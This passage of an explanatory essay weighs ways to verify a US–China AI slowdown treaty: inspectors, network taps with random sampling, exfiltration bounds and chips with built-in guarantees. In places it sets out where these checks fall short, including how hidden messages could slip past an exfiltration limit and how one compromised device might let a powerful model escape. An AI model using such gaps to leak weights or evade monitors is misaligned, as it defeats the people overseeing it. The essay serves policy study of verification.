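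The commentary also suggests that inspectors could search the records with AI agents, including the company's own. But an inspector who relies on the company's agent lets the company do part of its own inspection. An outside agent avoids this problem, though the company would then want to know what information the agent takes away.

### What would happen to trade secrets?

Inspectors with this much access would see almost everything worth stealing, but AI Frontiers replies that a rival state can steal most of it anyway. Researchers change jobs, publish their work and discuss breakthroughs on company chat, and foreign governments can bribe insiders or break into networks. Harack and colleagues make the general point that an inspection does not harm secrecy if it reveals only what the other side's intelligence agencies would have discovered without it.

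The principle is sound, but the commentary doesn't measure how much rivals already know. Theft takes time, and a spy usually gets only some of the files, not a standing right to read them all. Inspectors would also learn how a company protects its systems, which could make later theft easier.

The loss would also be uneven. Suppose one country is nine months ahead, and espionage normally lets the other narrow the gap to six months (both figures are invented). Inspectors might help the second country close most of the rest. This may not matter much while the agreement holds, because neither country is allowed to use the knowledge to race ahead. But if the agreement collapses, the country that was behind keeps what it learned.

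The reply also weakens the case for inspectors. If espionage were as easy as AI Frontiers suggests, each government could often learn from its spies whether the other was cheating. Inspectors would still have one clear advantage, which is that governments could use their findings openly. Governments are often reluctant to publish secret evidence in case it reveals how they got it.

The commentary's precedent is the inspectors who counted nuclear warheads in Siberia and North Dakota. Those inspections show that rivals will admit each other to extremely sensitive places. But the hosts could keep the warheads' designs secret during the count, whereas inspecting a whole lab would reveal its designs too.

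### Can inspectors understand the research?

AI Frontiers compares hiding an unapproved training run from inspectors to taking off in a plane without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison seems fair for a run that uses thousands of chips for weeks. It is less convincing for research, because a short experiment may matter more than a long one, and forbidden work can look like permitted work.

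For example, the commentary would allow training that makes a model harder to manipulate, as long as the model's general abilities don't increase much. Someone would have to choose the ability tests and decide how large an increase is too large. Specialists could disagree about both in good faith, and a minister could not settle the argument alone.

But the minister could send specialists who work for the government that relies on them. The FAA was in a worse position with Boeing, because the people who knew about the problem worked for the manufacturer. METR's review of Anthropic also showed how much access can matter. Whole-lab inspection gives the overseer's specialists the access they lack. For a government that already employs good AI researchers, access is harder to get than expertise.

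### Fingerprints and random checks

Cankaya's design, a working draft from June 2026, aims to give inspectors detailed evidence without letting them read a company's data. Cankaya considers totals too coarse, whether they count the calculations used to train a model or the computing used for training and for running models. Governments might require models to reason in text that people can read, allow companies to run only approved models, or ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. Two data centres could report identical totals while only one of them obeyed these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each piece of work the chips do. Thresholds in national laws have the same weakness, but domestic regulators can at least demand to see the model.

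The design places a network tap on every cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. The tap hashes the passing data and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The company keeps the data but can't alter it unnoticed, just as the host of a nuclear inspection couldn't swap the punched card.

Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random. The company loads the matching data into a small group of isolated computers in its own building. These computers confirm that the data match the hashes, repeat the work to see whether the declared model produces the same output, and check the result against the rules. They report the verdict and as little else as possible. A company that can't produce the data fails the check. If the repeated work gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate.

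Repeating the work exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they go, so the order of the additions can change the answer. If a machine keeps only two significant figures, (100 + 4) + 4 gives 100, but 100 + (4 + 4) gives 110. Cankaya proposes that companies record the details that determine this order, such as the type of chip, the software version and how many requests the chips processed together.

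### Why nobody has to trust the other side's chips

Nuclear rivals have struggled to agree on even a simple information barrier, so Cankaya thinks AI researchers should largely stop trying to build powerful processors that both sides would trust. Instead, at least three separate groups of computers would repeat the work, one trusted by the company's side, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Nothing would leave the room unless the results from every group matched.

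Each group has to receive the same data, so the design uses splitters that divide the light in an optical cable. The simplest kind is made of glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. A splitter also gives the company a copy of everything the tap sends, and the company recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't secretly sending anything else.

Both sides therefore need to trust only simple physical parts, such as glass, one-way links and enclosures. A technician can inspect the glass, and a minister can understand why three machines built by rivals are unlikely to produce the same false result. Specialists still have to judge whether the machines differ enough to avoid sharing a flaw, a problem that also affected the panel of nine AI models.

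Some rules will also need human or AI judgement. Software can easily confirm that a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether a conversation helped someone build a weapon is much harder. Cankaya does not specify which software should make such decisions, and notes that AI inspectors would have to resist attempts to mislead them.

### How many samples are enough?

If a share p of all jobs breaks the rules and inspectors check n jobs at random,

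chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. As in an election audit, the sample doesn't have to grow with the total.

| Share of jobs that break the rules | 300 samples | 3,000 samples | 30,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

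Inspectors who check 3,000 jobs a day check 30,000 in ten days. A company that breaks the rules in only 0.01% of its jobs would probably go undetected on the first day but be caught by the end of the second week. Sampling can therefore deter a government that wants to cheat without getting caught.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every violation they sample. If they recognise only half, p effectively falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, and their chance of finding a violation in 3,000 samples is only 78%. This matters most for rules that depend on judgement, such as a ban on certain uses.

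Sampling is also no more likely to catch a very harmful violation than a minor one. In a data centre that does five million jobs a day, a 0.1% violation rate means 5,000 forbidden jobs. If only one job is forbidden, 3,000 samples have a 0.06% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore good for detecting secret training or large-scale misuse, which take many jobs, but it offers little protection if a single answer could do great harm.

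### What the taps leave open

Under this design, a company's data would never leave its building, even in encrypted form. Inspectors would receive hashes and verdicts. Even a malfunction can reveal a little information, so the two sides would have to agree on how many malfunctions to tolerate before investigating.

Zero-knowledge methods could eventually replace the isolated computers. Cankaya cites an experiment in which one chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 28 chips could produce 3,000 proofs a day, although larger models would need more chips.

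Stock exchanges and telecoms companies already use network taps, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya published the draft partly to invite corrections, and lists basic open questions, including how to install the taps securely and power them. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use because chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, which taps at the edge of the group would miss. Baker and colleagues expect that engineers would have to redesign the hardware around the chips to capture all of it.

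*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that asks how well a permitted computation predicts the output. Anything it fails to predict might be a hidden message. In information theory,

unexplained information in bits = −log₂(probability that the permitted computation gave to the actual output).

Suppose the permitted computation gives each piece of text a probability of 99%. Each piece then leaves about 0.0145 bits unexplained, so a data centre that produces a billion pieces a day could leak at most about 1.8 megabytes a day in this way. At that rate, smuggling out a secretly trained one-terabyte model would take about 1,500 years. But 1.8 megabytes is enough for a short research finding, so the limit protects much better against smuggling models than ideas. The design is still a proposal, with a prototype planned.

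Taps are also useless in an undeclared data centre, so the two governments would still need to count chips or use chips that enforce the limits wherever they are.

### Rules built into chips

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that would sit beside the AI chip, inside a casing that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could prove to another government what the chip had done, or block forbidden work. Governments could also change the rules later without replacing the hardware.

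Secure chips have the greatest reach of the three approaches because they can prevent a violation, even in a building that inspectors have never found, while inspectors and network taps can only report one. Armed forces might also prefer secure chips, since a rival wouldn't need to know where the chips are.

It is hard to prove to a rival that such a device has no hidden function. As Huang explained, the reliable way to inspect a chip destroys it. Harack and colleagues know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so even if inspectors destroy one chip and find nothing wrong, the one still running could have a hidden function.

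Designers can reduce the problem by putting the security functions in the small processor. It doesn't have to be as fast as the AI chip, so it can be much simpler. It would still be far more complex than the vintage processors that Kütt and Glaser used. Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to make rivals trust it. Experts from many countries could review an existing design, or both sides could develop a new one together and justify every choice. Or each side could make its own processor, and the AI chip would work only if the two agreed.

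Governments would have to watch production too. Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one finished device in 1,000, including detailed imaging. The chance of testing at least one doctored device would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if someone had doctored 1,000 of them, but only 0.1% if they had doctored one. Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough for a powerful model to escape the system. Testing a sample therefore protects much better against a large secret training programme than against the theft of one model.

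Whoever controls the rules would have power over another country's computers. An American official might be able to shut down Chinese data centres, or a Chinese official American ones. Aarne and Petrie discuss safeguards such as requiring several governments to approve each change, but China would have to believe that the chip enforced that requirement. Checking this is as hard as checking for any other hidden function.

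### China's questions about the H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how easily such suspicions arise. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to meet US export rules for sales to China. The US government blocked the sales in April and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "backdoors", hidden functions that would let outsiders track or control it.

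The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor. It cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and American experts who had reportedly described tracking and remote shutdown as mature technologies. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or "kill switches", and argued that adding them would create weaknesses hackers could exploit.

China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so the episode isn't good evidence that its officials believed the accusation. But Nvidia had no quick way to disprove it. Publishing the design would have revealed trade secrets without settling the matter, and dismantling some H20s would not have cleared the rest.

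Winning China's trust would be harder for chips with built-in guarantees. Nvidia could say that the H20 had no mechanism for remote control, but a treaty chip might have one by design. Its makers would have to convince China that nobody could use the mechanism except as the treaty allowed. The Chip Security Act, the US bill on location checks for exported chips, could make this harder if Chinese officials come to see every security feature as American.

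### Six layers of verification

Governments can use more than one method. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models that the chips used | A rival may not trust the manufacturer, and flawed chips may need replacing |
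| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The most thorough taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Chips working harder than the declared work requires | The measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Employees may be too loyal or too few |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that conflict or don't make sense | Some people lie well |
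| National intelligence | Secret sites and plans | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Suppose three layers detect a particular violation with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. If they fail independently, there is a 79% chance that at least one will detect it (1 − 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). The layers can also protect each other, because tampering with chips or taps requires people, any of whom might reveal it.

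The layers are not fully independent, however. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all depend on people who know about the violation, so a very small and loyal group could weaken all three. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the staff who built the data centres. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is doing, and small, loyal groups may become more common. Whole-lab inspectors would also have fewer researchers to question and more machine-written work to read.

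The technical layers should become more useful as the human ones weaken, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could begin with little preparation, but they expect that governments determined to cheat could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

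### Is a treaty verifiable now?

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort, perhaps sooner. They think engineers might design and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused work, while new functions inside chips would take several years to reach enough data centres. They also suggest running two systems in parallel, one using security features that some AI chips already have and the other using network devices, so that a flaw in one would not necessarily defeat both.

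This seems to contradict AI Frontiers, which says that governments could verify a slowdown now, but the two start from different assumptions. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including that developers can spread training across many small sites, that a treaty may cover even military uses of AI, and that governments will insist on keeping their secrets. AI Frontiers drops the last assumption and would let inspectors read nearly everything. Most of the disagreement is therefore over how much the United States and China would be willing to show each other.

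A severe AI accident could change that willingness faster than engineers could finish new hardware. Governments might then start with counts and inspectors, and replace the most intrusive inspections as network taps became available. AI Frontiers expects a slowdown to provide time to develop better verification.

Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI inside weapons, even after five years of work, partly because armed forces would have to let a rival examine the devices they take into battle.
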